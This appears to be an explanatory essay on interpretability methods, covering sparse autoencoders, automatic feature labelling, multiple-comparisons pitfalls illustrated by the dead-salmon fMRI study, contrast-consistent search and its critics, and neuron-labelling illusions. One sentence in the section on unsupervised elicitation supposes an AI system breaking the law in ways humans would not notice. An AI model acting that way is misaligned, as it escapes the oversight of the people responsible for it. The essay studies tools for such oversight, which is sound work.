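# When unsupervised interpretability finds what researchers expected to see

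## Features, automatic labels and the dead salmon test

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Researchers can read every number but do not know in advance what the numbers stand for. Supervised methods start from a concept, such as positive sentiment, and look for it in the activations. Unsupervised methods search the activations for recurring patterns without a list of concepts, and a person or a language model names the patterns afterwards. Such a search might turn up something nobody thought to look for, but naming the patterns relies heavily on judgement. A researcher who expects a certain concept can often find a pattern that resembles it, whether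 or not the network uses that concept.

### Features as directions

An activation of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and in language models most neurons don't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

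A common explanation is that a network's features, the patterns it represents, lie along directions in activation space and not along single neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes each feature i as having a direction Wᵢ. When several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

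A network can store more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. A space of n dimensions can fit only n directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features stored along these directions overlap slightly, so one active feature looks like slight activity in many others. This interference matters little when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a tiny network that had two dimensions for five features. The network stored only the two most important features when the features were often present, but stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90 percent of the time.

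That network was a toy trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. The "one feature, one direction" part is also disputed. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) proposes an amended hypothesis in which some features need several dimensions at once. A method that returns a list of single directions has that form built in before it is run on any data.

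### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations really are sums of a few sparse features, it should be possible to work backwards from the sums to the parts. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Bricken and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023, as did Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The reconstruction has this form:

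x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation, b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is the strength with which direction i takes part. The whole set of directions is the dictionary, and each unit of it is a latent. The strengths come from an encoder:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

The encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix Wₑ, with two learned offsets, and the ReLU function turns every negative result into zero, so that the latent is simply off. Training then adjusts all the learned numbers to make this quantity small, averaged over many activations:

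loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term is the squared error between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total activity of the latents, which favors reconstructions that use few of them. The number λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Some later designs omit the penalty. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input.

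No term in the loss concerns meaning. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, stress that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular underlying structure is a separate matter. It therefore helps to distinguish latents from features. A latent is a unit of the dictionary and certainly exists, while a feature is something the network is supposed to represent, and a given latent may or may not match one. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also pointed out that an autoencoder is trained only on activations, so its latents could in theory reflect structure in the training text that the network does not use.

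### From latent to published label

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a single layer of 512 neurons and examined a handful of latents in detail. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active. When the researchers ablated the latent, removing its contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence, and the researchers could gather it because a computer can check whether a character is Arabic. They described these examples as cherry-picked for ease of analysis and noted that most latents, such as one concerning fantasy games, have no such simple check.

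No one can label features by hand at the present scale, so the labelling is automatic too. Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of dictionaries and similar tools that Google DeepMind (2025) released for models of up to 27 billion parameters, contains over a trillion trained parameters. (The team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs but hopes the tools will be useful to others.) Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for automatic labelling, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. One of their latents illustrates the steps.

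They first ran the model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then gave a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 of the activating snippets, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. They asked Llama to write a short description of what the active tokens had in common. This method, called automatic interpretation, costs about $200 per million latents. For the latent in question, Llama received the snippets that activated it most strongly and described it as representing the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, in physical barriers, chemistry or data processing.

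The last step is to score the label. A language model receives the label and a fresh set of snippets, and has to predict which of them activate the latent. Its accuracy is the interpretation score. Two versions are common:

- In **detection**, the scorer reads a whole snippet and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in it.
- In **fuzzing**, the snippet has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are in the right place. If the label is "the tight end position in American football", a mark around "tight end" is right and a mark around "about" is wrong.

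Guessing would get half the answers right. Labels that Paulo and colleagues assigned at random had a median score of 0.51 on both tests, while properly generated labels had medians of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. The buffer label scored a respectable 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. The team released labels for several whole dictionaries together with Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up latents.

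A label can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. One latent, labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The label describes the right kind of word but doesn't help predict which passages contain an active one. Both scores also share a weakness, which is that the random snippets used for comparison are usually easy to reject. Most latents are active on less than 0.1 percent of text, so these snippets usually have nothing to do with the label. For example, if a latent responded to "bank" only in passages about rivers, the label "the word bank" would still score well, because random snippets hardly ever contain the word.

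Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a label as a hypothesis. They count selected activating examples as weak support, correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate support, and tests against near misses and counterexamples as stronger support. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points to a tension in practice at Anthropic, where Bricken and colleagues did their research: the company's work acknowledges a sharp distinction between latents and human concepts, yet depends on the two matching to learn anything about the model.

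### Where expectation enters

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". Honest researchers can have this bias, and it can enter work with dictionaries in three ways.

Nobody studies all of a dictionary's tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have to choose a shortlist. They often use contrastive selection, which compares how latents respond to texts that show a concept and texts that do not, and keeps the latents whose responses differ most. This method will produce a top twenty for "deception" even if the network has no representation of deception.

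The next step is to name the latent. A latent that is active on sentences like "I'm sorry, but I can't do that" could represent refusal, apology, or first-person negation, and someone who studies refusals will probably see refusal. Using a language model to choose the name does not remove this problem. Paulo and colleagues told Llama to give a final interpretation and not to list possible ones, so a confusing set of snippets still yields one description, phrased much like all the others.

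The choice of examples is the least visible of the three. When Paulo and colleagues drew snippets for the buffer latent from its whole range of activity instead of just the top, the new label also covered "buff" in the sense of an enthusiast and Buffy, the television character, and its scores rose to 0.95 for fuzzing and 0.93 for detection. A figure with only the strongest examples would have supported the conceptual reading and hidden that the latent responds to a string of letters at least as much as to an idea. Similarly, 98 percent of the Arabic latent's strong activations fall on Arabic script, but only 25 percent of its faintest ones do. Wider sampling does not always help, though. For a food-related latent, it produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored barely above chance, while the label from the top examples scored 0.89 on both tests.

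### The dead salmon

The same difficulty arose earlier in brain imaging. The best-known demonstration is a poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, presented at the Human Brain Mapping conference that June, according to Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish*. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, a stand-in for neural activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The researchers put one dead salmon, about 18 inches long, in the scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling.

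A later journal paper of the same title by Bennett, Baird and colleagues gives the full design. The researchers showed the fish 48 photographs in 12 blocks. Each block had four photographs, shown for 2.5 seconds each, followed by 12 seconds of rest. The scanner recorded 140 images over 5.8 minutes. (The poster gives 15 photographs and 5.5 minutes.) For each voxel, the researchers then tested whether the signal differed between photographs and rest. They set the threshold at p < 0.001, meaning that a difference large enough to pass would occur less than once in a thousand tests if the photographs had no effect, and they ignored groups of fewer than three voxels. Many published studies at the time used similar thresholds.

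Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed. They included a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity.

The explanation is multiple comparisons. A threshold of one in a thousand lets through about one pure-noise test in a thousand, so 8,064 tests should produce around eight false hits. Standard processing also blurs each voxel into its neighbours, so false hits form clumps that look like a brain region. Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two corrections for the number of tests. One limits the probability of even one false hit (the family-wise error rate), and the other limits the expected share of false hits among all hits (the false discovery rate). No voxel survived either correction, even when they relaxed the limit from 0.05 to 0.25. All the major software packages included these corrections, but in 2008 only 193 of 260 fMRI studies in *NeuroImage* used one.

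In a blog post that Stanford Law School reproduced, Bennett wrote that some false positives were to be expected in so much data, and that their location was what was striking. Location matters for interpretability too, because anyone would have taken a spurious hit in the water around the fish for noise, while the same hit in the brain is easy to explain as a real result.

### The same arithmetic for latents

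A dictionary offers more opportunities for false hits than the salmon scan did. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes one with 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Suppose a researcher tests whether each latent responds differently to texts with and without some concept, at p < 0.01. If no latent has any real link to the concept, the researcher should expect about 737 false hits (73,728 × 0.01).

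Sorting by strength is of limited help. The most extreme of 73,728 independent chance results will typically have a p-value of around 0.000014, which looks overwhelming to a reader who does not know how many others there were. The same problem arises even when some links are real. If 50 latents truly responded to the concept and the test detected every one, the list would hold about 787 latents, of which about 94 percent would be false. With 737 false hits to choose from, a researcher who reads their top examples has a good chance of finding several that seem to fit the concept.

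A stricter threshold reduces the number of hits but doesn't prevent a related error. Researchers who pick the voxels with the largest effect, and then measure the effect in those voxels on the same data, will get an inflated answer. As the psychologist Edward Vul told Science News, picking the biggest effects from a great many voxels guarantees big effects. *Trawling the brain*, the feature that includes his comment, also reports an estimate that 42 percent of the fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 contained some form of this mistake. A latent chosen for its response to one set of texts should likewise be measured on a different set.

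### Null models

The salmon was a null model, a system chosen or built to lack the claimed property and put through the same analysis for comparison. Random groups can also serve as a null model. Science News describes a team that found 13 brain regions in which men and women differed during a language task. The researchers then shuffled the men and women into two random groups and found 14 regions in which those groups "differed". Paulo and colleagues use random labels as a null model for interpretation scores.

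*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" narrowly, for a full analysis that returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its example is BERT, an older language model, with entirely random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of the activations correlated with positive or negative sentiment at p < 0.05. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network (one with the same architecture and random or shuffled weights) are harder to deal with, because no such correction removes them. Activations in a random network still depend on the input words, so an analysis can find real patterns there that do not come from training.

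If the null model gives the same result as the real system, the result is no longer evidence for the claim, though the claim may still be true. The dead salmon did not show that living brains fail to respond to faces. If the real system does clearly better, the comparison rules out one rival explanation, and which one depends on what the null model keeps. The salmon scan kept the scanner's noise but removed brain activity, while the shuffled groups kept the living brains but removed the difference between the sexes. If a random label scores 0.51 and the real label scores 0.80, the real label carries information about when the latent is active, but the comparison doesn't show whether the network uses that latent.

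*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such artefacts "a low bar". When several incompatible explanations fit the same activations equally well, the question is not identifiable, meaning that the available evidence does not single out one answer. All of those explanations might still beat a randomised network.

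## A search for what a model knows that found other patterns

A language model can output a false statement even when its activations contain the information needed to answer correctly, for example because it has learned to imitate a common misconception. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, might recover that information. But training a probe normally requires correct answers, and nobody has them for the hardest questions. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that seemed to avoid this problem. CCS looks for a single direction in activation space instead of a whole dictionary. The premise is that truth satisfies rules of logic that few other features satisfy, so searching for a direction that satisfies those rules should find truth.

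### How contrast-consistent search works

The researchers wrote out each yes/no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true. They ran both texts through the model and recorded the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations also differ simply because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers normalised the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". They hoped the difference left within each pair after this normalisation would mostly concern truth.

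A probe then turns each normalised activation φ into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true:

p = σ(θ·φ + b)

Here θ is the direction, b is an offset, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Let p⁺ be the result for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the result for the "No" text. Training adjusts θ and b to make this quantity small, averaged over all pairs:

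loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The term in square brackets is the consistency loss. It is zero when p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the formula adds a confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is zero only if p⁺ or p⁻ is 0. The probe's answer to a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and anything above 0.5 counts as "Yes".

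Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, topic classification and reading comprehension. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for prompting the models directly and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct answers. Two further results suggested that CCS was finding something general. CCS trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent when transferred to other datasets. When the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the direct accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS scored 83.8 percent. A footnote weakens this second result as evidence of a gap between what the model outputs and what it knows. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the extra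 text may have lowered accuracy just by being unfamiliar.

### Where labels came in

Swapping every p⁺ with its p⁻ reverses all of a consistent probe's answers but leaves its loss unchanged. Training therefore sorts the questions into two groups without establishing which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the correct answers and reported the higher accuracy, so a probe that got 30 percent of a test set right would count as 70 percent accurate.

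This uses labels for only one choice per test set, and it can't turn a useless probe into a good one. But it means that human answers, rather than the search, determined which group was called "true". In principle, logic could determine this without labels. If statements A and B fall into different groups, then "A and B" is false, so whichever group it falls into must be the false one. Burns and colleagues suggested using conjunctions this way, and Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used them in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

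Burns and colleagues also used labels to balance the training data, so that each dataset contained equal numbers of both answers. Someone without labels could not do that. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS performs worse on unbalanced data.

### Any yes/no property attains the best possible loss

These problems are fixable, at least in principle, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues disputed the premise itself in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (December 2023). They use "knowledge" to mean real-world information encoded in a model's weights, and they proved that the CCS loss does not favour knowledge over anything else.

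Their first theorem is that, for any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its answers are exactly h. The proof is by substitution: the consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

Two questions are enough to see it. The correct answer to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 81?" is "Yes". Compare a probe for truth with a probe for the property "the question contains a digit":

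| Probe | Question | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Cats | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min(1, 0)² = 0 | Yes |
| Truth | Sum | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min(1, 0)² = 0 | Yes |
| Digit | Cats | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min(0, 1)² = 0 | No |
| Digit | Sum | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min(1, 0)² = 0 | Yes |

Both probes have zero loss, but the digit probe gets one question right and the other wrong. Reversing its answers only changes which one it gets wrong. Burns and colleagues typically trained on 600 questions. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to assign 0 or 1 to those questions, and each has a matching probe with zero loss.

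A probe that responded only to digits would give the same number to both halves of a pair, so its consistency loss would be high. To get zero loss, the digit probe has to respond to a digit together with "Yes", or to no digit together with "No". CCS can find such a probe only if some direction in the network's activations represents that combination.

A real probe's sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers probes whose outputs fall in between. Given any trained probe and any rule g, a new probe can be made by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the trained probe's answer differs from g. The new probe's answers follow g on every question and its loss is the same, so a low loss is not evidence that a probe tracks truth. The proof uses a corrected version of the loss because the original slightly favors low outputs. Under the original loss, a probe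 forced to output one constant would do best with 0.4.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that both theorems show only that arbitrary solutions exist. They don't show that training finds these solutions or that a linear probe can express them. The solution training reaches depends on the model, the prompt and the optimisation algorithm. In practice, training could still find the pattern that corresponds to truth, and only experiments can establish whether it does.

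### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The experiments used three of the original datasets: IMDb film reviews, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and topic classification (DBpedia). Farquhar and colleagues tested T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They also tested Chinchilla, a larger model with 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe 50 times, each from a different random starting point, and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

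They also tried two standard methods on the differences between the two activations in each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means divides the data into clusters, here two.

The researchers added "Banana" to the end of half the IMDb prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means had all classified the reviews' sentiment well under the ordinary prompt, but with the added words their accuracy fell to 50 percent, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, as did CCS from many seeds, in some cases with 100 percent accuracy. On DBpedia, however, PCA and k-means still found the correct topic, and T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant in general.

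Real data won't end in "Banana", so the next test used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and said she thought the review was either positive or negative, chosen at random. The methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This took one mention of her opinion with Chinchilla and T5-11B, and about five with T5-FLAN-XXL.

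Farquhar and colleagues caution in a footnote against concluding that the probes had found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once as Alice's view and once as the proposed answer, and a probe that detects whether the two words match would give the same results.

**An implied opinion.** In the third test, the prompt implied Alice's view of the text through worked examples instead of stating it. In these examples Alice, an anti-capitalist, classified texts correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she deliberately gave the wrong answer. On Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while doing fairly well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the right answer, and T5-FLAN-XXL showed no effect. This is much weaker evidence than the other two tests provide.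 However, T5-11B produced an unplanned example, because its CCS probes seemed to have learned mainly whether a text was about a company, even under the ordinary prompt.

**Prompt wording.** The last test varied the wording of the prompt without adding a distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with a plain prompt and better when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. The other models showed less systematic differences. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge. That is debatable, because Burns and colleagues had already noted that CCS needs the model to be actively evaluating whether the text is true, and instructions might well affect that. Either way, a researcher without labels has no principled way to choose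 the prompt.

### What was doing the work

Farquhar and colleagues report that Scott Emmons had already pointed out in May 2023 that, in the original results, plain PCA on the contrast pairs was 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS. In the current version of the original paper, PCA's accuracy is 70.1 percent and CCS's is 71.2 percent. PCA has no loss for consistency or confidence, so most of CCS's performance seems to come from the contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

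PCA is somewhat sensitive to consistency, however. Suppose a direction gives scores a and b to the two halves of a pair. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is the average of a² + b² − 2ab. That is largest when the scores are far from zero and have opposite signs, which is close to what the CCS loss rewards. The two methods may agree partly because they favour nearly the same thing. But the direction of greatest variance reflects whatever pattern is most prominent in the data, which might be sentiment or the presence of the word "banana".

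So logical consistency does not single out what a model knows. CCS can still classify text without training on labels, since it did find sentiment under the default prompts. Farquhar and colleagues also think contrast pairs may remain useful for interpretability. Distractions may have a smaller effect than they suggested. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which proposes grouping similar activation pairs and normalising each group separately, mostly confirms that probes follow salient features but finds a less pronounced effect for standard CCS.

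Burns argued in a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might recover superhuman beliefs. He also had a possible answer to the problem of rival solutions. As Farquhar and colleagues describe his view, only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. They disagree that there would be so few, because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own.

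### Unsupervised elicitation in 2025 and 2026

Burns was also among the authors of the best-known successor to CCS, and that paper accepts the criticism. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, write that CCS and similar approaches often cannot find knowledge because many other prominent features also satisfy logical consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), does not use activations. It searches for a complete set of labels for a dataset, and gives each candidate set this score:

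U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I

P is the probability the model assigns to the label yᵢ on the example xᵢ after reading the other examples with their labels. The sum, which the researchers call mutual predictability, is high when each label is easy to guess from the rest. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked as true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the most probable label, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if U goes up. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers U, which helps it escape a poor start.

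ICM did far better than CCS. On TruthfulQA, a model trained on ICM's labels reached 90.9 percent, close to the 92.0 percent from training on correct labels, while CCS reached 63.0 percent. On checking solutions to school maths problems, ICM reached 77.0 percent, correct labels 78.1 percent and CCS 67.0 percent. The CCS results used its best layer and the better of its two possible labellings, which gave CCS an advantage in these comparisons.

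Mutual predictability removes most of the rival solutions. A random assignment of labels can have a perfect CCS loss, but it gets a low score from ICM because no label helps to predict the others. A regular pattern that the model easily picks up from examples could still score well, whether or not it is truth. Wen and colleagues also built a task in which the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, and the prompt asked only which was better. ICM did no better than chance, and they conclude that it cannot elicit a concept unless the concept is already salient to the model.

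Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the missing supervision is already in the pretrained model. They treat ICM as a close variant of a search for the set of answers that is most predictable as a whole. They prove that, among methods that penalise answers for being hard to compress, the one with the best worst-case accuracy guarantee uses the model that best approximates the process that generated the correct answers. The theorem assumes that some labelled examples are available, and they conjecture that it extends to the case with none. The result fits Farquhar and colleagues' claim that the success of CCS depends on the model's biases and not on consistency as such.

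The first broad tests of how often those biases favour truth are discouraging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They did not test ICM. Their closest substitute was bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly gives the model its own earlier labels as examples. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had studied simple methods of this kind in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* to learn which parts of ICM matter. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

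Their version of the Alice test added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that more salient distractions do more damage.

One test used political statements with no added distraction. Each statement was labeled for factual correctness and, separately, for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness. The exception was a combination of many PCA directions, but it made the equivalent error on a dataset of online comments.

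The methods were also too confident about questions with no factual answer. In their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers report that when they mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

More than three years after CCS, Canavan and colleagues still used labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true". They could see these failures only because they had correct answers to compare with. They warn that if someone used such a method to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways humans would not notice, there would be no correct answers to check against, and the method could track the wrong pattern without anyone finding out.

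## Naming a feature from its strongest examples

Unlike the yes/no questions used to test CCS, a neuron or latent has no known correct answer to check a label against. Most labels rest on top-activating examples, the inputs on which the unit responds most strongly. These examples are unrepresentative because they show only the unit's strongest responses, and only in the text the researcher searched, so a label can fit every example and still be wrong about the unit.

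### A BERT neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at Google ran into this problem. They were looking for meaningful neurons in BERT's last layer, and neuron 221 seemed to be one. They searched 164,246 questions from Quora, and those that activated the neuron most strongly included some about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. The researchers then ran sentences from Wikipedia through the same model, and the top sentences opened with a date and described historical events. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something.

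To find out how common this was, they took four collections totaling 624,712 sentences and picked the top ten sentences for randomly chosen neurons. They did the same for random directions in activation space, and drew other sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
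|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences were mostly real, since random sentences rarely had one. But they often did not carry over to other text, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions were also as good as neurons at producing readable examples, so such examples were no evidence that a neuron was a special unit of meaning.

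Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy separate regions of the space, so each has different sentences at its edge. Similarly, the people in a country's ten northernmost houses probably share a dialect, but that dialect isn't what "north" means and would differ in another country.

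The annotators also affected the results. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. The most unusual 1 percent of the Quora questions supplied 48 percent of the top activations, but the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10 percent, so a few strange sentences did not cause it.

This result shows that one collection's top sentences can't establish what a neuron means, but it doesn't make BERT's directions meaningless. For 915 common tokens, the researchers sorted sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. If the groups were in random order, this pattern would appear one time in 60. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron–token pairs showed the pattern, and 1.9 percent showed it in all four collections, a small share but far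 above chance. Such directions are hard to spot from ten examples because most sentences involve several concepts at once.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly addresses this concern. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token and takes its examples from the Pile, a mixture of many text collections. Such neurons should behave alike in any context. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

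### GPT-4 labels for 307,200 neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. To label a neuron, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from excerpts on which the neuron was highly active. It then used only that explanation to estimate the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the estimated and true activations, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

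According to OpenAI's summary of the work, over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those humans wrote. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for layer 10 and reports that scores fell in deeper layers and larger models.

Bills and colleagues reached an average score of 0.718 in layer 10 by replacing single neurons with directions, which they adjusted until each direction's activity matched an explanation. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a direction optimised to fit its own label should score well whether or not the network uses it.

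OpenAI warned at the time that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they only describe a correlation.

### Errors in the best labels

Four months later, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined the labels that had scored best. The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700, or 0.6 percent, that scored at least 0.8. They read each label as a strict claim that the neuron is active on text that fits the label and on no other text.

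The researchers tested the two halves of this claim separately. First, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence containing each, then checked whether the neuron activated. This measures the label's precision, the share of fitting text that activates the neuron. Then they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to check whether it fit the label. This measures recall, the share of activating text that fits.

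The labels averaged 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for the F1 score, which combines the two. Random pairings of labels and neurons scored zero, so the labels did carry information. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's own score, which suggests a higher score did not mean a better label. But the sample contained only scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range, so the score may still separate good labels from terrible ones.

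Even an accurate label would only describe when a neuron responds, and the network might not use that response. To test whether it does, Huang and colleagues chose tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the values of certain neurons with the values those neurons had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons carry the year, the model should now output 2001. The tests covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which account for 27 percent of all labels.

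Except with numbers, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing them by directly measuring how closely they tracked the concept worked far better on every task, so the layers contained neurons that mattered, and choosing by label missed them. But the researchers never found a task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. Part of the failure may therefore come from analysing single neurons, not from GPT-4.

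Vague wording makes these labels hard to refute. More than 30 percent of them contain the phrase "related to", and it's unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" should cover pasta.

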